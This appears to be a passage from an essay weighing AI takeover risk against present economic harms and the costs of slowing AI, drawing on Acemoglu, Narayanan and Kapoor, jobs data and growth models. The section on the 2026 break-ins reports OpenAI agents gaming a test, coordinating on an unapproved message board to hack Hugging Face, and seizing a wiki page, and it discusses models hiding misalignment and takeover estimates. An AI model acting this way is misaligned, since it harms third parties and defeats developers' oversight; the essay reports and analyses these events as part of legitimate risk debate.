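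Christiano's estimates from November 2026 are much higher. He told Patel that the risk of an AI takeover within a year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly above 10% if developers went at full speed. He also saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. If a takeover requires superintelligence, his figures imply that superintelligence would lead to a takeover well over 30% of the time. Carlsmith's chain gives 7.9%, assuming its first claim is true. The two men were not describing quite the same machines, but the gap is too large for earlier arrival dates alone to explain, and Christiano is also far more pessimistic about what happens after the machines arrive.

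### What the break-ins of 2026 show

Until recently, the evidence for the middle of the chain came mostly from theory and laboratory experiments. The July attack on Hugging Face, by OpenAI agents trying to cheat on a test, gave both sides a real case to argue about. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on a message board that nobody had approved. According to Jackson and Ford's *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack.

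An OpenAI team had noticed an agent using a message board in late May, weeks before the attack. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company missed several such signs or failed to act on them. OpenAI at first saw the attack mainly as a security problem, but later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*). In September it emerged that another group of its agents had taken over a page on a German wiki, an incident the company had not disclosed.

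These incidents are strong evidence that developers cannot yet reliably control what their agents try to do. They also show that large numbers of agents can work together against their developer's wishes, an advantage that Carlsmith listed as a possibility five years earlier. Amodei was struck that some agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. The agents were pursuing a good result on a test and treated other people's computers as a means to it, which required no hatred of people. Those who argue that AI could cause a catastrophe expect trouble to start this way.

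These incidents are weak evidence about extinction. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. The fourth claim in Carlsmith's chain requires more than $1 trillion of damage, and even Amodei's botnet might not reach that. People contained the attack, and OpenAI paused some of its training afterwards. So the attack should raise anyone's estimate of how hard alignment is, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a failure could grow until nobody can stop it. That depends on whether oversight improves as fast as the agents do.

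In his botnet forecast, Amodei assumes that agents will grow more capable while staying as misaligned as they were in July. OpenAI and its rivals now have strong reasons to train the misalignment out, but a model that had only learned to hide it would be hard to distinguish from one that had lost it.

### Guesses with a percent sign

Many critics scorn estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction, often called p(doom). Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". She argues that rain forecasts are based on physics and long records, and estimates of the risk of dying in a plane crash are based on a century of aviation data, but AI has never caused an extinction, so there is no base rate. She quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write that forecasters of AI extinction "aren’t drawing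 on any special knowledge, evidence, or models". In her view, averaging many baseless guesses only produces another baseless number.

Much of this criticism is right, and Carlsmith had already made some of it himself. He called his figures subjective and unstable, and reported that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He published them because two people can agree that a risk is "significant" when one means 2% and the other 50%. Estimating each step of the argument separately lets them see where they disagree.

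The lack of a base rate also counts against low estimates. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million has no more data on extinctions than someone who puts it at 10%. Shendruk remarks that religions have predicted the end of the world for thousands of years and have always been wrong. But nobody would have survived to record a correct prediction. The failed predictions are a good reason to distrust prophets, but they are very weak evidence about AI.

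Researchers have data for part of the argument. They can measure what models can do, how much of the work in AI labs models carry out, and how often models break rules. The evidence is weaker for later steps in the argument, and there is almost none for the step from serious damage to the permanent loss of human power, which separates a serious accident from an existential catastrophe. Anyone who uses 10% in a budget calculation as if it were a measurement is claiming to know more than Hubinger or Hinton does.

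Amodei objects to the numbers for a different reason. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how companies train their models and whether governments make them hold back dangerous ones. An estimate of p(doom) is therefore partly a forecast of how people will react to such estimates. Bengio makes his case without relying on a number. "Nobody has a crystal ball", he told the Canadian committee, and since researchers disagree about which scenario is coming, he wants governments to invest in finding out and to make sure of avoiding the catastrophic ones. Economists have a good deal to say about the separate question of how much governments should spend to avoid a danger that nobody can measure.

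### Whether the companies gain from the alarm

The other common objection is about the companies' motives. Quartz wrote that Amodei's January essay on the dangers of AI "also reads as a positioning statement". Alexander distinguishes three versions of the suspicion. Companies may warn about AI's dangers to advertise their products, to distract people from the harm that AI does now, or to bring about rules so strict that only a few big companies can meet them. The second version is close to Shendruk's view.

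Alexander's best evidence against all three is that Amodei was discussing AI risk years before he founded Anthropic, so he could hardly have been advertising the company. He took part in a long debate about the risk from superintelligence in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he did not work in the technology industry. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he was talking in public about how to get rival organisations to cooperate on safety.

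Some people have also risked or given up money to issue these warnings. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, though this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI full time. Alexander overstates the point when he writes that Hinton had no affiliation with a major AI company, but Hinton did have less to gain from hype after he resigned. If money explained people's views, Yann LeCun, who runs an AI company worth $3 billion, should be issuing warnings too, but he is not worried.

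All this shows that many of the warnings are sincere, but not that they are correct. Some of Field and colleagues' interviewees said that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for the leading AI companies. If so, the alarm inside those companies reflects whom they attract as well as what their staff have seen. At universities, by contrast, one interviewee said that a researcher who raises the subject risks "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

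A company can also act as if it did not believe its own sincere employees. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. In November Anthropic promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future AI more capable. Häggström had earlier compared the industry to a car doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) he wrote that Amodei was offering to slow down to 85.

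Competition can explain the 14 days without any bad faith, because a company that waits alone for a year lets a rival take the lead. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), the blogger Mowshowitz paraphrases Pachocki as saying that OpenAI will hold back by itself if necessary but cannot solve the problem without others. The lobbying is harder to excuse as a response to competition, because a law requiring audits of every company would also bind OpenAI's American rivals.

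## The case for putting present economic harms first

Few of the people who put economic harm first think AI is safe. Acemoglu has warned about its dangers for years, but he argues that giving in to fear is the worst response, as Lichtenberg reported in *Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis* (2026). He would rather people discussed corporate power, lost jobs and inequality. Those who share his priorities mostly expect AI to change the economy over decades, and they can point to evidence that some ordinary harm has already begun.

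### Acemoglu's estimate of the gains

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimated how much AI will add to total factor productivity (TFP) over ten years. He first circulated the paper in April 2024. The method comes from Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. When an activity becomes cheaper, TFP for the whole economy rises by the saving multiplied by the activity's share of the economy:

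rise in TFP ≈ share of the economy affected × average cost saving

Suppose that answering customers' questions takes up 1% of the economy and new software makes it 10% cheaper. Customers get the same answers, and the staff and equipment this frees can produce something else, worth about 0.1% of output. Even if the software did the whole job for free, the gain would be only about 1%. Multiplying a task's share of the economy by the cost saving gives an accurate estimate for small changes. It is less reliable for large ones, because people buy more of whatever has become cheap and the tasks that are still expensive start to limit the rest of the economy.

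Acemoglu needed four numbers.

| Input | Value | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work, weighted by its value, that AI could affect | 19.9% | Ratings from 2023 of which job tasks a language model could speed up |
| Part of this that firms will find worth automating within ten years | 23% | A study of computer vision |
| Average saving in labour costs | 27% | The average of two experiments, on writing tasks (40%) and customer support (14%) |
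| Labour's share of the cost of these tasks | A little over half | Industry data |

The first two give the share of the economy affected, about 4.6%. The other two give an average cost saving of about 14.4%. Multiplying these results gives a 0.66% increase in total factor productivity over the decade. The estimate in the 2024 draft was 0.71%, with a slightly higher cost saving.

Acemoglu then lowered the draft's estimate further, to less than 0.55%, because the experiments had tested easy tasks with a clear measure of success. AI will next have to deal with harder tasks, where the right answer depends on context and good work is hard to define precisely. He still held roughly that estimate in June 2026, according to Lichtenberg's *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (2026), and expected GDP to rise by 1% or 1.5%. GDP rises by more than TFP because firms also invest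 in more equipment.

These figures are totals for ten years, though they are easy to misread as yearly. In Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Tyler Cowen pointed out that 0.71% over ten years is only about 0.07% a year. He would have found 0.71 percentage points a year plausible. In June 2024, the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put other published inputs into the same kind of formula and got a middle estimate of 0.68 points a year, in a range from 0.07 to 1.24. Estimates based on Hulten's theorem therefore need not be small, and they depend much more on the inputs than on the theorem.

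Most of Acemoglu's inputs are based on early models. The people in the writing experiment used the original ChatGPT, and the customer support assistant was even older. None of the studies covered agents that work alone for hours. By 2025, AI systems matched or beat industry professionals nearly half the time on one set of economically valuable tasks, according to research that Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) cite in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*. Someone redoing the calculation today would surely raise at least the first three numbers.

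But some of them matter less than one might expect. If firms found it worth automating all of the exposed work instead of 23% of it, the gain would be 2.9% over the decade. If AI also did all that work at no cost, the gain would be about 10.6%, or one percentage point a year. A much larger gain would require AI to take on the four fifths of work that the raters in 2023 thought it could not affect. Acemoglu agrees. He told Lichtenberg that for huge productivity gains from automation, "we really, really need something close to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do nearly everything a person can). He doubts that AGI is close, because current models do badly in too many parts of real work.

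Acemoglu's calculation also leaves out new products and faster science. He did not expect AI to change science enough to matter within ten years. That view is harder to defend now that AI is proving famous conjectures, although a proof can take a long time to lead to a product people buy.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists whom Shendruk quotes against forecasts of extinction, expect AI's effects to come slowly even if the technology keeps improving fast. They set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term does not imply that AI's effects will be minor. They reject the view of AI as something like a separate species that will decide its own future and ours.

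A technology has to pass through several stages before it changes much. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. People and firms then decide to use the products (adoption), and use spreads through society as organisations and laws adapt (diffusion). Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, *AI as Normal Technology*, use programming as an example. The language model is the invention and an AI code editor is the product. Early adopters use the editor to make simple apps, and much later people might expect software made for each user.

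Different obstacles slow each stage, and a better model removes only some of them. Electricity is the standard precedent. Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. Productivity rose decades later, after they had rebuilt their factories around many small motors. Prospect gives two examples from AI. Systems for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, have often failed when hospitals tried them on real patients, and self-driving cars took far longer than expected because so many unusual situations arise on the road.

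*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) also warns against confusing access with use. Almost a year after OpenAI gave ChatGPT users "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, less than 1% of users chose them on any given day. Most American doctors reported using AI, but this included having it transcribe dictated notes. Only 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. These figures are old by AI standards, but they show that headlines can report rapid adoption when the way people work has changed very little.

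If use spreads slowly, people have many chances to step in. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI does good or harm when someone deploys it, so governments and firms can concentrate on that stage and worry less about how fast models improve. They also think people can control AI without solving alignment, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". The controls would be outside the AI system, so it could not remove them by becoming more capable. For example, a bank doesn't need to know an agent's goals if the agent cannot move money without a person's approval. They expect people's work to consist increasingly of controlling AI, and the most likely harms to be familiar ones from earlier technologies, such as inequality.

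The attack on Hugging Face poses a problem for this argument because the harm came before deployment. Guardrails were switched off and warnings were missed, so the attack looks more like a failure to use ordinary controls than proof that they cannot work. But if a leading AI company neglects these controls while racing its rivals, controlling AI is harder than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, even if the technical part is easy.

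They point out that their economic and safety arguments barely overlap, so a reader can accept one without the other. The economic argument has held up better. A hospital's purchasing rules can delay the replacement of its staff by AI, but they don't restrain an AI agent that has escaped from a laboratory.

### How small gains can do large harm

Acemoglu expects little from AI but still worries about what it will do to workers, since a machine can replace them without saving much money. Suppose a machine does a task for $86 that used to cost $100 in wages. The economy gains $14, but the person who did the task loses $100 of income until they find other work. A small saving doesn't create much demand for workers elsewhere, so technology that is only just good enough to replace workers may be the worst kind for them.

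Acemoglu explained the wider theory to Cowen in July 2026, in Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026). Automation moves tasks from people to machines, which reduces labour's share of national income. Wages can still rise, because a richer economy needs more workers for the remaining tasks, but in his theory this is never enough to restore labour's share. New kinds of work can restore it. He said that about 40% to 50% of work in the United States today is related to new tasks. The danger is a repeat of what happened when American factories brought in robots. Automation then far outpaced the creation of new tasks, and wages fell for people in jobs such as welding and painting.

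Cowen was not convinced. He cited a study of France in which automation did not reduce labour's share of income, and said that the American share had fallen only from 62% to 60%, counting employees' stock in their companies. He also objected that the new tasks often come from machines too. Acemoglu agreed with the last point, and said the outcome depends on what firms choose. Japanese, South Korean and to some extent German carmakers redesigned jobs when they brought in robots, and created many new tasks that American carmakers did not. Acemoglu accepted that the effect is harder to trace in whole economies than in single firms or industries, which is a weakness in a theory about shared prosperity.

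In his 2025 paper, Acemoglu predicted that AI will widen the gap between income from capital and income from work. He expected it to increase inequality between groups of workers less than earlier automation did, because AI affects a broader range of groups.

This theory is why Acemoglu wants to steer AI towards helping workers do things they could not do before. After signing "We Must Act Now", he wrote that the present focus on AGI is "in all but name, an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work" (Axios). The companies could choose to build something else, and he calls steering them "a first priority". He is more afraid that they will reach AGI than that they will fail. If they do reach it, he said in The Logic's *Any huge productivity boom from AI will take longer than tech expects*, it will be "goodbye to democracy, goodbye to shared prosperity, goodbye to jobs". He told Lichtenberg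 that revolutions had followed wherever 30% or 40% of new graduates could not find work. His worst case is therefore a political disaster that starts in the labour market, with AI that works exactly as its owners want.

### What has happened to jobs so far

The best data on this come from ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could affect, and compared employment before and after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

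Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread displacement. Employment in the firms they studied grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. They cite three earlier studies that also found no broad decline in exposed jobs, and McCrory at Anthropic reached much the same conclusion about unemployment.

The exception is workers aged 22 to 25, whose employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three fifths. Their employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% a year earlier. Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap.

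Firms are mostly hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them, and base pay has hardly changed. Employment has fallen mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Where people use it more as a helper, employment is flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. This distinction is the most important one in Acemoglu's theory, although the data cannot show whether anyone could have steered firms from one kind of use to the other.

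Nobody has shown that AI caused the gap. In *The AI Employment Gap for Young Workers Has Widened to 19%*, a summary of the revised paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues list several reasons for doubt. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Their estimates that account for each firm's overall hiring have also become more sensitive to how they set up the analysis.

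The main rival explanations have problems too. Rising interest rates hurt the technology industry, but the gap kept growing long after rates peaked. It also remains when the team leaves out technology firms and computer occupations. The pandemic distorted hiring, but by November 2022 exposed young workers had returned to roughly their earlier relative position, and they have since fallen well below it.

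Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger also report a fall in junior employment, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026). SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, describes studies of the United States and Britain in which young workers exposed to AI fared worse in hiring from 2022. That is a little early for AI to be the cause, since ChatGPT came out only in the last weeks of 2022 and firms needed time to learn what it could do.

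AI probably explains some of the 19%, but not all of it. This is real harm to people at the start of their careers, and it may be a first sign of worse. But it is far smaller than the mass unemployment some AI executives have predicted, and people who rank jobs first because the harm is already here should acknowledge that it is small so far.

### The borrowing behind the boom

Some economists worry less about what AI will do than about how companies are paying for it. In September 2026, Duncan Weldon wrote a column called *AI Risks* for the Clark Center Forum, run by the Chicago body that polls economists. After mentioning p(doom) and the suspicion that the warnings are marketing, he wrote that "whether one takes this scenario seriously or not", other risks are hard to ignore. He put "old-fashioned overvaluation and overconcentration" first, followed by circular financing.

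Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI company that spends the money on the investor's chips. Both companies look healthier than they would if the money came from outside, and if one gets into trouble, so does the other. Weldon wrote that the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres, were likely to invest about $800 billion in 2026. He quotes Goldman Sachs, which expected AI investment in the United States to rise from 1.8% of GDP in 2026 to 2.8% in 2028. The bank found this reassuring because investment in earlier build-outs peaked at between 2% and 5% of GDP. But Weldon lists the railways and the internet among useful technologies that investors overvalued.

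Two months later, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and warned that stress in one part of the financial system was becoming more likely to spread to others. According to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank expected the hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice the 2025 amount and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings.

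If Acemoglu is right about productivity, there is more reason to fear a crash. Goldman's forecasts of AI investment for 2026 to 2028 add up to about 7% of a year's GDP. On Acemoglu's figures, AI would make the economy only 1% or 1.5% larger, and that gain would take a decade. Companies must also keep spending to replace their chips every few years, and part of the benefit goes to customers rather than investors. Sales abroad help American AI companies, but their shareholders are still clearly counting on much more than Acemoglu expects. If AI improves quickly, the investments would be safer, but jobs would be less secure. Early in 2026, according to Weldon, investors sold software shares because they feared that AI worked too well.

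Weldon left aside the question of how likely extinction is, as economists often do when a danger falls outside their field. Reed Albergotti, a technology journalist, went further in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself* (2026) and argued that people who blindly believe the warnings will miss risks such as economic destabilisation. It is possible to watch for both kinds of risk. In the same summary that included its warning about borrowing, the Bank of England noted that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to align and control AI agents, and that AI was making cyberattacks a more prominent threat to the financial system.

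### Today's tasks and tomorrow's systems

The main objection to this argument is that nobody can predict what future AI will do from a list of tasks today's AI can do. Acemoglu's formula depends on the share of work that AI can affect, and people who expect superintelligence think this share will approach 100%. The formula would fail at that point, because it was not designed for large changes. The jobs data have the same limit, because they all come from a time before such systems existed.

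The AI Futures Project, whose members also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years, makes a similar case against Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It denies that advanced AI will spread slowly, that progress has strict speed limits, and that control without alignment is enough. Slow adoption looks less certain for an AI that can do an entire job, because a firm might take it on much as it takes on a new employee, whereas the firm has to reorganise itself around a tool that does a fifth of everyone's work.

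Acemoglu can reply that his forecast covers only ten years and that he said what would prove it wrong. His estimate is still useful as a forecast of what AI will add to the economy if it stays well short of AGI, though it is probably too low. But it is not evidence about whether AI will stay short of AGI, so it is not a reason to rank the dangers of AGI last.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a more ambitious reply. They expect AI's effects to be slow because laws, institutions and habits change slowly, however capable the models become, so a new breakthrough "shouldn't cause you to be more skeptical of our views". They argue that even AI that improves itself would face these limits, because better technical design cannot remove them. Karger and colleagues' survey gives them some support, since the economists in it expected only modestly faster growth even from very capable AI. The survey shows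 that many economists share this view, but it doesn't show that the view is right.

In a footnote to their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. At the time, they thought the field was nowhere close to it. A year later, OpenAI's researchers were relying heavily on agents. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Narayanan and Kapoor's November 2026 essay with Rishi Bommasani, takes the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it leads to superintelligence.

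## The case that slowing AI would cost too much

Narayanan and Kapoor expect laws and habits to slow AI's effects whatever anyone decides. John Cochrane, the Hoover Institution economist who scorned "We Must Act Now", is more worried that governments will slow AI on purpose. He and Tyler Cowen think the world's largest loss over AI is likely to be the growth, medicine and knowledge that people give up out of caution.

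### Cochrane's objection

Cochrane's reply to the statement began "You must be kidding". He was glad that no self-appointed policymaker had steered the steam engine, and he wrote that the people who steered nuclear power "destroyed it", Axios reported. He said on the Cato Institute podcast *AI must we act now* that vague fears had shut off nuclear power for a generation, which led to expensive electricity and a climate problem. He believes Europe lost a generation of benefits from genetically modified crops in the same way.

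He thinks AI could do harm. When the host asked what should rank above lost jobs, he put "unknown unknowns" first, well ahead of cyberattacks. But he would deal with harms as they appear, as people did with aeroplanes. In an earlier essay, which Sooran quotes in *Cochrane's Law*, he asked whether a safety regulator in 1910 could have written the rule book for the Boeing 737. He also wants economists to follow their own procedure of identifying a market failure before proposing a rule, and then showing that the rule would fix it. Otherwise, he expects big AI companies to use regulation to keep out competitors, and he expects officials to censor chatbots if they must approve them before release.

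Waiting does not help, though, with a disaster that nobody survives. The market failure is also fairly easy to name. A company that risks everyone's lives keeps the profit if things go well, but people who never bought its products share the harm if things go wrong. Economists call harm that falls on outsiders an externality, and it is the textbook reason for regulation. Cochrane's doubt that governments would choose the right rules is harder to answer. But when his host mentioned governments' advance orders for mRNA vaccines, he agreed they were a great example of successful steering.

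Cowen signed the statement that Cochrane attacked. In *Economics Links, 7/19/2026*, Kling (2026) asked how Cowen could sign it when "any libertarian" could tell him it would not end well. Cowen had given a possible answer on Marginal Revolution in March. He trusts private companies with strong AI more than he trusts the government, but he thinks a government with no say would "lunge and take over the whole thing". He would therefore give it some control, but not too much.

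### What a delay costs

The opportunity cost of a choice is the value of the best alternative it rules out. Small differences in economic growth make this cost large over time. Suppose someone earns $50,000 today and their income grows as fast as the economy.

| Yearly growth | Income after 20 years |
|---|---|
| 2% | $74,300 |
| 2.5% | $81,900 |
| 3% | $90,300 |
| 2% for two years, then 3% | $88,600 |

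With 3% growth instead of 2%, this person earns $16,000 a year more by the end of the period, and about $145,000 more in total. Cowen himself thinks AI will raise growth only from about 2% to about 2.5% because of human bottlenecks, according to the summary of a keynote in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026).

But the $16,000 is the cost of never having the faster growth. A two-year pause only postpones it, which costs this person about $1,700 a year by the end, or 2% of their income. Even that assumes AI adds nothing to growth during the pause. A commenter on *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* expects growth to exceed 5% a year even if AI's basic intelligence stopped improving in 2027, because people would still be adapting it to robots and other uses. Longer delays would cost more. The AI Futures Project wants to put off superintelligence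 until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Fourteen years of 2% growth instead of 3% would leave incomes about 13% lower in 2040, though a ban on superintelligence alone would not stop all of AI's contribution to growth.

Slowing AI could delay treatments that would save lives. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If AI led to treatments that prevented 1% of these deaths, a one-year delay would lead to about 620,000 more deaths. If each of those people would have lived another ten years, the loss would be 6.2 million years of life. These figures depend on a one-year pause in AI delaying the treatments by a full year. The delay would be shorter if clinical trials hold up medicine more than a shortage of ideas does.

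The Trump administration worries that a slowdown in AI would slow the economy now. Smith (2026), in *Roundup #88*, puts the administration first among five groups opposing a slowdown. Dayen (2026), in *Will an AI Slowdown Tank the Economy?*, describes AI investment as "the only thing propping up the broader economy". Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, replies that people who say this subtract data centres from GDP and assume that nothing replaces them, when the workers and money would be used elsewhere. He is probably right about the long run. But builders and loans take time to move to other projects, and after so much borrowing, a sudden stop could still cause a recession.

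### How growth could make the world safer

Some economists go further and argue that faster growth reduces existential risk. Cowen's blog recommended an essay to this effect by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI, in Marginal Revolution's *Stagnation is the real risk* (2020). Aschenbrenner and the economist Philip Trammell have since developed the idea into a fuller model. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start from the hazard rate, the chance in any given year that people cause an existential catastrophe. The chance that they never do is

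survival = e^(−X)

where X is the sum of the hazard rates over all future years. If technology stops advancing while the world is still dangerous, X grows forever and a catastrophe is only a matter of time. Long-run survival therefore requires the hazard rate to fall towards zero, and faster progress gets people there sooner. A stage of technology with a hazard rate of 0.1% adds 0.1 to X if it lasts a century, but only 0.05 if it lasts fifty years.

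They expect the hazard rate to fall because safety is a luxury that people buy more of as they get richer. In the model, a planner decides each year what fraction x of the possible consumption A people will enjoy, and gives up the rest for safety:

consumption = A × x

hazard rate = constant × A^α × x^β

In the model, better technology makes people richer but also puts them in more danger, and a society can give up some income to be safer. A poor society gives up none and accepts the growing danger. A rich one benefits less from each extra dollar and has more to lose, so it gives up some income for safety. As a society grows richer, the hazard rate therefore rises and then falls, a pattern the two economists call an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve for pollution.

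In their example, technology grows by 2% a year, the hazard rate today is about 0.1%, and humanity's chance of long-run survival is about 65%. A sudden ten-year leap in all technology would raise that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. The hazard rate keeps rising for another 25 years or so. Under their formula, it eventually falls by only 0.4% a year, a pace at which it takes more than 170 years to halve.

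### When growth does not make the world safer

The result depends on risk aversion, γ. If γ is above 1, doubling people's income cuts the value of an extra dollar by more than half, and they move money into safety fast enough to have a chance of surviving. If γ is 1 or less, catastrophe is certain however fast the economy grows, and if γ is below 1, faster growth can bring it sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, a central estimate in macroeconomics. They also assume that β is greater than α, meaning a society could make itself safer by spending all its new wealth on safety. In the original version, *Existential Risk and Growth*, Aschenbrenner warned that catastrophe may be unavoidable if the danger grows quickly with the size of the economy and research soon yields less and less.

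Speed also helps only if protection speeds up along with everything else. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety policies improve at a pace that doesn't depend on technology, and faster technology reduces the chance of survival to zero. Many AI researchers have a similar fear, that models will improve faster than alignment research and laws. Slowing only the most capable models is different from the general slowdown that the two economists warn about. But the more the rest of science depends on those models, the closer slowing them comes to a general slowdown.

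The danger may also come from creating a technology rather than living with it. If each new system carries a fixed risk when first switched on, building the same systems sooner does not change the total risk, and never building the dangerous ones is safest. If running many experiments at once is more than proportionally riskier, speed makes things worse, according to a passage from the December 2025 version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026). Losing control during rapid self-improvement seems much like this case. Even so, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude in that version's abstract that the safest growth rate is "typically positive and may easily be high", because some risky technologies already exist.

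Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume a planner far more sensible than most governments. In a 2019 forum discussion of the idea, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter objected that fear of being conquered can drive spending on dangerous technology "no matter how high consumption levels are". Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their result. They also write that the result is not an argument against regulating risky technologies, since growth in their model makes people safer largely by bringing strict regulation sooner.

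Faster, please!'s *AI acceleration* nevertheless concluded from their work that slowing AI "may be the biggest risk of all". The numbers in their example do not support this. Stopping all technology at today's level for ten years would lower the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. If ten more years of alignment research cut the risk from AI by two percentage points, the pause would make humanity safer on balance. Aschenbrenner himself thinks control needs urgent work, and wrote in For Our Posterity's *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk* that people are "not currently technically on track" to achieve it.

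### A few years against everything

One reply to the opportunity-cost argument is that a delay loses a few years of AI's benefits, while extinction loses all of them. If the benefits would last 1,000 years at a steady level, a one-year delay loses a thousandth of them, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.1 percentage points. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make a similar point about growth. When the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough as people get richer (γ above 1), the gains from faster growth come mostly in the short run, but the losses from a catastrophe are permanent. The economist Chad Jones has modelled this trade-off for AI.

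The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, answers that many people alive today would die waiting. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if superintelligence put an end to ageing. If x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, building it lengthens the average life when

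(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below 97%. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. The same arithmetic would also approve of killing 97% of people for certain so that the rest could live for 1,400 years, and almost nobody would accept that bargain.

The 97% figure comes from comparing building AI now with never building it. When Bostrom includes the option of waiting while safety improves, he often recommends a delay, usually of less than ten years. He would rather build quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, still finds the case for speed "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations, and counting them would greatly strengthen the case for waiting.

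Even counting only people alive today, a delay would not have to reduce the risk of extinction by much to be worthwhile. Roughly 0.75% of the world's people die each year. Even if superintelligence would end all death the day it arrived, a one-year delay would save more lives than it lost if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) makes a related calculation for a one-year pause in all of science. If the pause can postpone new dangers that would otherwise start now, its benefits equal its harms when those dangers add 0.132% to the yearly risk. That threshold is more than three times the specialists' estimate and about sixty times the superforecasters'. Hubinger's estimate of 10% per decade, or about 1% a year, is far above it. If the dangers are already here, pausing science postpones only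 the benefits.

### Rivals who do not slow down

A delay can also add to the danger. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that superintelligence could protect people from other threats, such as engineered viruses. On his account, waiting tends to reduce the total risk if AI accounts for a large part of it, but to increase the total if AI's share is small. Cowen (2023), in *There is no turning back on AI*, made a similar point and added that the calm of recent decades was ending anyway, so the world did not have the option of "ongoing stasis". He feared that if Americans waited, they would get a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem, and he saw no prospect of an international agreement. Cochrane likewise says that the United States can slow AI at home but not in China.

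In September 2026, American officials' main public argument against slowing AI was that the United States could lose its lead to China. The day after Amodei called for a slowdown, President Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins" and blamed unnamed "negative forces" for the warnings (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). A few days earlier, Bessent had said that if China pulled ahead, "then nothing else matters", according to Axios. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*).

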